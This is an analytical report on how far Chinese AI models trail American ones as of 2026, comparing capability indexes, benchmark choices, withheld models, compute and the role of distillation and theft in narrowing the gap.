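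According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index currently uses 41 benchmarks. To exclude weakly connected models, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the frontier's steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

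Both CAISI and Epoch AI reduce capability to one number. Ho and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, and they chose it to see whether the simplest approach would work. It mostly does, with the fitted values explaining 81 percent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. If Chinese laboratories concentrated on a few skills, an overall index would exaggerate their lag in those skills and understate it in the rest.

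### Reading the lag off the calendar

Once every model has a score, Epoch AI calculates China's lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI treats scores within 1 point of each other as equal, and it averages the daily lags over the whole period.

Averaging is useful because scores rise in jumps. Between Chinese releases, the best Chinese score stays the same, so the lag usually grows by a day every day. When a better Chinese model comes out, the lag can fall by months. A commentator who quotes the lag on the day of a big Chinese release will therefore report a much smaller figure than one who quoted it the day before.

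The 1-point tolerance can change the measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, has an ECI of 149.94 and GPT-5 has 150. On a strict comparison, GLM-5.1 hadn't caught up with GPT-5, so its lag was the eight months since GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. With the tolerance, the two models count as equal. The lag then runs from the release of the next clearly better American model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, in mid-November 2025, and is about four and a half months. The 0.06-point difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in GLM-5.1's score, for which Epoch AI gives a range of about 148 to 157.

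CAISI and Epoch AI also measure the lag from different dates. CAISI measured V4 Pro's lag from the release of the American model it resembled. Epoch AI counts from the day a better American model surpassed that one. These dates can be several months apart, so the same match produces a shorter lag under Epoch AI's rule.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, using a statistical test instead of a fixed tolerance. The comparison is relevant to China because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. For the May 2026 version, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the ECI each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model had the higher ECI in at least 5 percent of the samples. By this test, the average lag from January to May 2026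 was four months. It would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed a strictly higher score.

The 5 percent rule favors the follower when the scores are uncertain. Noisier scores make it harder to show that the follower is behind, so they shorten the measured lag even if the models haven't changed. The four-month figure is therefore best read as a low estimate, and the six-month figure is closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

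An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, averaged over scores instead of days. For each ECI score that both sides had reached, it measured the time between the dates they reached it. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Compared with averaging over days, this method gives more weight to periods of rapid progress and less to long stretches with little progress.

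### Neighbouring models or fitted lines

No American model has exactly the same score as the follower's model, so scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag. An analyst can measure from the nearest American frontier model above the follower's score, which gives a shorter lag, or from the nearest one below, which gives a longer lag. The third way is to fit a smooth line through each country's frontier models and measure the distance between the lines in months. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 got 4.4 months from the model above, 5.3 from the model below and 6.1 from the fitted lines.

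scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Their weakness is that they hide sudden changes. If a Chinese model is a real leap, the line through its weaker predecessors drags it back. This may be why the fitted lines put Kimi K3 further behind than either neighbouring model did.

To calculate a forward-looking lag, an analyst has to extend the follower's trend line into the future. A projection by scaling01 has Chinese models reaching the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch in April 2026. The 90 percent band, about 9 to 14 months, accounts for error in fitting the line but not for a possible change in the trend.

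Those 11 months start on the date the leader reached the score. From July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out, the remaining wait was less than eight months. A government needs the 11-month figure to estimate how long its advantage at a given level will last, and the shorter one to estimate how soon its rival will reach that level.

### Converting points into months

If only the gap in points is available, the formula for straight lines gives a quick estimate:

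lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of 7 points between open-weight and closed models. At 15 points a year, that gap converts to 12 × 7/15, or 5.6 months, but Epoch AI measured the lag directly as 3.5 months.

Much of this difference probably comes from how each method treats small gaps. The direct measurement counts the follower as level when its score isn't significantly lower, whereas the conversion counts every point. The 2026 figures fit this explanation. The average gap was 8 points, which converts to 6.4 months, close to the six months Epoch AI gets when it requires a strictly higher score and well above the four months it gets with the 5 percent rule.

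The conversion also depends on the period used for the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. The earlier rate must have been about 8 points a year, so a 7-point gap would have equaled more than ten months. Epoch AI later estimated that scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a 7-point gap equals six months. So if the Chinese lag in months has fallen since 2023, faster progress at the frontier could explain part of the fall, even if the gap in points has not narrowed.

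### Dating a fixed level

An analyst can calculate a lead without growth rates by recording when each country first reached a given level of capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 matched it on the ECI about 14 months later. A student project at SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI research, uses this method for each American advance, counting the days until a Chinese model reached the same level.

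This approach still needs a rule for what counts as a match. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as having caught up only because Epoch AI ignored a difference that small. The rule also affects the lead measured for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had already come within a point of o3 at the start of December 2025.

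A fixed level is most useful when the level itself matters, as with a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. But the lag is unknown until the follower reaches that level. For a level at the current frontier, an analyst can say only that the lag is at least as long as the time since the leader reached it.

The research organisation METR has developed a measure, the time horizon, that makes such levels easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well. They fitted the relationship on about 60 percent of the models METR had tested and checked it on the others. The scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62 percent for the median single benchmark.

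Their formula gives a rough estimate of when Chinese models reached a given horizon. A one-hour horizon corresponds to an ECI of about 143. In Epoch AI's scores, the first American model above 143 was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025. The first Chinese model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, about four months later. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had scored a fraction of a point below 143. If the threshold were half a point lower, the lag would be seven months.

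By the same formula, a follower 7 ECI points behind has a time horizon about a third as long as the leader's. If the best American model could handle tasks that take a person three hours, the best Chinese model would handle tasks that take about one. Any flaws in the benchmark scores carry over to these estimates, so a model tuned to public benchmarks could have a shorter horizon on METR's own tasks than the one estimated from its ECI.

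## How far behind are Chinese models, and why do the answers differ?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best released American ones, though individual tests have given anything from about five weeks to a year. Epoch AI has the longest record. On its capabilities index, the ECI, American companies have held first place since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

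In June 2026 Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it most closely matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

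AISI tested models on both specific cyber tasks and simulated computer networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The longer lags probably come from the network tests, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2 only matched Anthropic's nearly seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on these tests.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared Chinese and American models more broadly. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a narrower test, in which models reason from photos about assembling IKEA furniture.

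The longest recent figure is a forecast by Tom's Hardware, which wrote in late November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The article started from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It argued that tighter rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) would slow Chinese laboratories. It didn't show how these causes add up to nine months.

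The same article says that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on a cyber version of the ECI, so the figure does not measure general ability or the distance to Opus 5.5.

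| Date | Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | about 3 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro, on its own choice of tests | about 2 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 |
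| By June 2026 | Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 on one index, 4.4 to 5.3 on another |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
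| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Projection for Chinese models | up to 9 |

The rows don't form a trend, because the tests differ and some rows compare open-weight with closed models instead of Chinese with American ones.

### Kimi K3, from no lag to 11 months

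Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based that claim on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In Arena's rankings, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in general text. Opus 4.8, the oldest of those three, had come out only seven weeks before K3, so K3 had practically no lag on Arena.

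scaling01 calculated longer lags in several ways. The author is an independent blogger and was working with about a day's worth of outside test results.

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, fitted lines | 6.1 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, Moonshot's trend | 8.6 |
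| Forward to Mythos Preview, Zhipu's trend | 8.8 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, all Chinese models | 11 |

The two indexes disagree mainly because they contain different tests. The index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines benchmarks of economically useful work. By scaling01's count, 58 percent of its weight goes to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. K3 is good at both. The preliminary ECI included FrontierMath, the very hard mathematics benchmark on which K3 trailed a seven-month-old model.

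Before Epoch AI's first results came in, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3. The actual benchmarks gave 155.5. The ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the difference equals more than two months of progress. Even the benchmark-based score has a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2, equivalent to nearly four months. The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months looks more precise than it is because it treats K3's score as exact.

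The last three rows are forecasts, counted from the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and they contradict each other. Moonshot's own trend implies that it will reach Mythos Preview's score in December 2026, but the national projection has China first reaching it in March 2027. The projections differ because each fits its line to a different set of models. The shorter ones also reflect some selection, since scaling01 picked the two Chinese laboratories that were improving fastest. The target score is uncertain too. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a 90 percent range of 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, that range spans almost seven months.

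Five or six months is probably the best of these answers to the general question, because the ECI covers more kinds of skill. The Artificial Analysis figure is more useful to a company that wants a model for coding or office work.

### Developers choose their own tests

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and scaling01 found that none of the 35 tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. The results are good evidence that K3 was near the frontier in coding, but weak evidence of how far behind it was overall.

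Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding as between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it almost level with the newest Anthropic models on general release. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench test. Zhipu's own results also vary a lot. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 came within one point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long engineering projects, but scored only half as much as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, which includes building compilers. Zhipu published both results, but a reader who saw only the first would think the lag had almost vanished.

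GLM-5.3's results are similarly uneven within one field, cybersecurity. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Zhipu reported 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a timed test of the same skill, GLM-5.3 finished 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 finished 247. Nobody had independently verified these scores when Zhipu announced them. If they are right, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5, then about two months old, at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them.

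Independent testers also find different lags for different skills. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month. It scored 93 percent on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest for high-school students, slightly better than GPT-5, which was three months older. On all three of CAISI's cyber and software benchmarks, it did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months older. The lag was longer still on METR's tests of long tasks. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, cites METR's time horizon of 58 minutes for the model, about the same as for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. Chinese models tend to be strongest on short problems with definite answers, such as those in mathematics contests.

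### Public questions and private ones

When a benchmark's questions are public, they can get into a model's training data, or developers can train it on similar ones, so the score rises faster than the skill. Ihle thinks his estimate nearly doubles on private tests because Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. According to Hindustan Times, GLM-5.2 fits this pattern on two private tests. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about common sense.

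Some private tests give the opposite result. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new exam on office work, such as sorting through messy files with conflicting information. GLM-5.2 couldn't have been trained for the exam, yet it beat GPT-5.5, which was two months old. The next month Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 second on its private benchmark of long knowledge-work tasks, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. So keeping the questions secret doesn't always lengthen the measured lag. Chinese models may really be closer to the frontier in office work than in common sense.

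CAISI's two software benchmarks, one private and one public, allow a closer look:

| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 81% |

Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both the private test and the public one. The gap in points is larger on the private test (19 points, compared with 12 on the public one), which seems to support Ihle, but the same gap in points can represent a different ratio of odds depending on the scores. GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 differs between the tests even when measured in odds, which are 5 times GLM-5.2's on the private test and only 1.4 times on the public one.

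One possible reason is that Anthropic's models also do better on SWE-bench Verified than their other scores would predict, as Ho and colleagues found. Whatever raises GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark, whether practice or real ability at this kind of task, seems to raise theirs too. Tuning to public tests therefore can't be unique to Chinese developers, and its effect on the measured lag depends on which American model an analyst uses for comparison.

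Prompts also affect the results. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu had recommended, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A tester who used a standard prompt for every model would have found a longer lag in mathematics.

### How a 3 percent gap can hide months

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported the smallest gap it had ever recorded between the best Chinese and American models. Mint reports that the analyst, Robert Lea, used LiveBench, a benchmark that combines several kinds of task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4, a gap of 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

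This gap is measured in points, so the lag in months depends on how fast the best American score had been rising. If it had been rising by a point a month, DeepSeek would be a little over two months behind, but at a point every three months, the lag would be about seven months.

The fall from 15 percent to 3 percent also doesn't prove that the lag shrank. No model can score more than 100, so progress on any benchmark slows near the top, and the gap in scores narrows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. For example, if the leader scores 60, 75, 83 and 86 at six-month intervals and the follower gets each score six months later, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 8 and then to 3, while the lag stays at six months.

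This compression is extreme in some of CAISI's tests. On one mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5, but on PortBench they scored 42 and 80 percent. On another contest, GLM-5.2 was ahead, with 97.8 percent against 95.0. These contests are too easy to rank the two models. At 83 points, LiveBench has more room left, so compression is probably only part of the explanation there. DeepSeek may also be close to the frontier on the particular skills LiveBench tests.

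Stanford's AI Index for 2026 likewise measures the gap in percentages. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, it reports that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries' models have swapped first place several times. Epoch AI has ranked American models first without a break since 2023. Both can be right, because a Chinese model can lead on one benchmark without leading on an index that combines dozens.

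Percentage gaps also change when the tests change. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis index and GLM-5.2 scored 53, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* gives scores of 51 and 39 on a later version of the index. The gap between the two models grew from 16 percent to 24 percent because the firm had replaced some of the tests. By late November, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 65 to 47 on this index, a gap of 28 percent, about a month after Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a gap of 3 percent.

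SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains that the gap keeps reopening because each generation of models has its own benchmarks, and followers catch up on them just as the leaders move on to something new. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on a set of tests where OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5. But three months earlier OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, which made a different set of benchmarks important. Analysts who keep to one set of tests will therefore tend to find that China has almost caught up, while those who switch to new tests as soon as they appear will tend to find a large American lead.

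### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates use models that outsiders have been able to test, and they usually count from public announcements. Laboratories finish their models earlier than that. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for longer than the follower does, the lag between releases is shorter than the real one:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

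Secrecy distorts the measured lag only if American and Chinese laboratories delay releases by different amounts, because equal delays cancel out. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month to the Chinese lag.

Two models with advanced cyber capabilities give a rough example of how the lag depends on which dates are compared. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its employees got a version of it, and gave access only to selected defenders of important software. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release it about two weeks later, after safety checks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and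 has an interest in warning about it. The lag is nearly five months from Anthropic's announcement to Zhipu's planned release, but more than five and a half months between the earliest dates on which each model is known to have existed. The second figure is slightly too long because Zhipu must have finished GLM-5.3 some time before announcing it.

A withheld model that is far ahead of the follower does not change the backward-looking lag. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 and Mythos Preview about 161, so scaling01's estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months would be the same if Mythos Preview had never existed. But Mythos Preview widens the capability gap, and K3's successors will need longer to reach the frontier that includes withheld models than to reach the released one.

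The best American model can also be missing from the comparison. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the next day, and its published comparisons left out Fable 5, which was no longer available, and Mythos, which had never been on general release. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi accepts a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only under several conditions, including ignoring the Mythos models and counting from public release.

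In July, scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing them was uncertain, and that this made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. The wide gap on the Artificial Analysis index in November fits this, since several American companies had released much stronger models by then. The change of tests also accounts for some of the gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

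Estimates of the Chinese side have the same weakness. Outsiders know even less about what Chinese laboratories have finished but not released, and a government that expected a conflict would have good reason to keep its best model secret.

### Price, tokens and the number of copies

Two models with the same score can use very different amounts of computing power, so a state may be able to run far more copies of one than of the other.

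Chinese models usually cost less than American ones. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 was comparable in ability to Opus 4.8 but cost $0.94 per task, against $1.80. Opus 5 scored only three points higher than GLM-5.3 but cost $2.34 per task, against $0.68. But the cheapest model at a given level may be American. In July, small models from OpenAI and Meta matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 for $0.21 and $0.26 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32.

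Prices are a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country could run, because companies can accept low profits or sell at a loss. A better guide is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model produces. A reasoning model may produce many thousands before it answers. Hindustan Times cites a study by Du Zheng of Georgia Tech and coauthors in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get much the same result. On a software engineering test, GLM-5.2 used so many tokens that it cost more than its American competitors despite its low price per token. Chinese services also slow down or fail at busy times because the companies are short of computing power.

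These disadvantages multiply. If China had a sixth of America's computing power, as ChinaTalk's count suggests, and its models needed twice as much computation per task, it could do only a twelfth as many tasks at once. This would be true even if its models were zero months behind on every benchmark.

Extra computing power can also make a model more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured time horizons on 291 cyberattack tasks. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind, and horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the model's horizon rose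 from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

At that doubling rate, the longer horizon equals about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models. The result comes from one model on one set of tasks, and the gain could be smaller elsewhere. It still suggests that a state with plenty of chips could make up for an older model by letting it work longer, and that the present leader, which also has more chips, is further ahead in practice than a test with equal budgets shows.

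### Is CAISI a neutral judge?

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind is among the longest of the broad estimates, and CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has "its own political agenda". The article contrasts CAISI's view that the gap is widening with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had been fairly steady.

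CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also sets the export rules for chips. It isn't obvious which answer the department would prefer, since a long lag suggests that the controls work and a short one is an argument for tightening them. CAISI's main defence is that it chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. The selection could still have been unfavourable to V4 Pro from the start, and outsiders can't check PortBench, one of the tests that hurt V4 Pro most, because it is private.

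CAISI took steps in its evaluation of GLM-5.2 that give some reason to trust the results. It used Zhipu's own prompt for mathematics, which raised the Chinese model's scores, and it reproduced Zhipu's published results on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly. It did switch off some of the American models' safeguards so they would refuse fewer tasks. Ordinary users can't do that, but it is the right choice for estimating what the United States could do with those models.

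Other testers' results are also close to CAISI's. AISI, which works for a different government, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, compared with CAISI's four. Ihle's eight to ten months on private tests is longer than anything CAISI has reported. Only the developers, who have the most to gain from a short lag, report clearly different figures. CAISI's claim that the gap is widening has much less support, because its overall estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro in April to about six for GLM-5.2 in July.

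## How quickly can a lead be lost to copying?

A lead in months can disappear much faster than a lead in chips, because knowledge can be copied. If a rival copies a laboratory's training method, the months the laboratory spent finding it no longer count towards its lead. A rival can also copy a finished model, because its parameters are just numbers in a file. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, so a rival that wants more chips has to make, buy, rent or smuggle them.

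Copying can bring a follower's lag close to zero, but it can't put the follower ahead, because the follower can only copy what the leader already has. Copying also leaves the input ratio unchanged. A state with fewer chips would still run fewer copies of the model, and it would fall behind again when the leader finished its next model.

### Staff, open models and theft

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article against giving up AI safety rules to win a race, Abiri (2025) notes that trade secret law can protect a specific secret but not the general skill an employee takes to the next job. He also reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. This is weak evidence that methods are flowing to China, because it shows only where people studied, and many of them may work for American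 laboratories. Published research probably helps Chinese laboratories less than it used to, since American companies now publish little about how they build their best models.

Copying is faster when developers release a model's weights openly. According to Abiri, developers released 65.7 percent of the large general models of 2023 this way, up from 44.4 percent in 2022. But these shares count models of every quality, and the American frontier models are closed, so open weights do little to shorten China's lag behind the United States. They help other states more, because a state with enough chips to run a leading Chinese model can download it and roughly match China. A release also can't be undone. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, developers soon built many new models from it.

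Theft of a closed model's weights would have the most sudden effect. If the stolen model were the leader's best, the thief's lag would fall to zero without any training, then grow again once the leader had something better. The best-known cases involve secrets about methods. Abiri cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A successful theft of weights might never become public, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

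### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a developer uses a competitor's model in breach of the owner's terms.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the use of US AI models to train Chinese ones, for the story *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In a project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This saves computing power because the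 stronger model has already done the heavy computation of finding a good solution, which the developer can reuse in later training runs.

According to Anthropic, the most valuable material for copying a model is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning shows the steps that a final answer leaves out, so a weaker model can learn from it how to approach similar problems.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer that relies on it still needs advanced chips. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory that has no process for training a skill can improve enormously by copying a model that has it. Much other distillation only cleans up existing data, a task that several companies' models can do.

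### The September 2026 accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's count had reached nearly 200 million.

On 8 September the US government made its own accusation in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies say that DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against four American model families since late 2024, and that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They add that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost leaves out the cost of data from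 distillation. Their strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They are more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. China's Commerce Ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, which it attributed to changes to the model's architecture. In talks with American officials that month, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual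 property.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models. Anthropic can see the traffic to its own models, and some of the documents Reuters found are Chinese researchers' own accounts of the practice. The evidence is much weaker that their success depends mainly on distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

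Counting exchanges with Claude can't settle how quickly copying erodes a lead, and the counts don't track the quality of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures of more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July, 23 million by Moonshot over the same months, and 3.4 million by Zhipu in June and July. Yet Zhipu and Moonshot, not Alibaba, built the Chinese models that drew the most attention that summer for coming close to the American frontier. A few well-chosen exchanges may help more than many ordinary ones, and Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the Chinese laboratories could do that.

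### Was GLM-5.3 a distillation story?

Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that distillation, or copying another model's answers, wasn't the major factor in that model's success. Zhipu started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and extended its post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills. This post-training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Zhipu says it used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute than before. A laboratory can't get those environments, or the systems for running them at scale, through distillation.

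Lambert gives several other explanations for how Zhipu keeps up. He thinks it releases models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American competitors and doesn't process images. Zhipu may care slightly more about public benchmarks. Its staff are very skilled and have close ties to Tsinghua University. Chinese laboratories also seem to buy practice environments from American data companies, though he is unsure how many.

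Quick release makes the lag look shorter than it is, but it doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 was so much better than GLM-5.2. The trade in training environments could explain some of the improvement. This trade is also a kind of copying, since Chinese laboratories may be buying the same material that American ones train on. Better defences against distillation wouldn't stop it.

However, Anthropic says Zhipu extracted Claude's reasoning for use in GLM models, including through 770,609 exchanges in ten days. All the exchanges it attributes to Zhipu date from June and July, just before GLM-5.3 was announced in August, and such data helps most in post-training. Copied reasoning may have given the model a better start before reinforcement learning improved it further. Lambert is probably right that distillation alone can't account for GLM-5.3, but he relies partly on Zhipu's own description of its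 training, and Zhipu would have little reason to mention copying.

### The squeeze of late 2026

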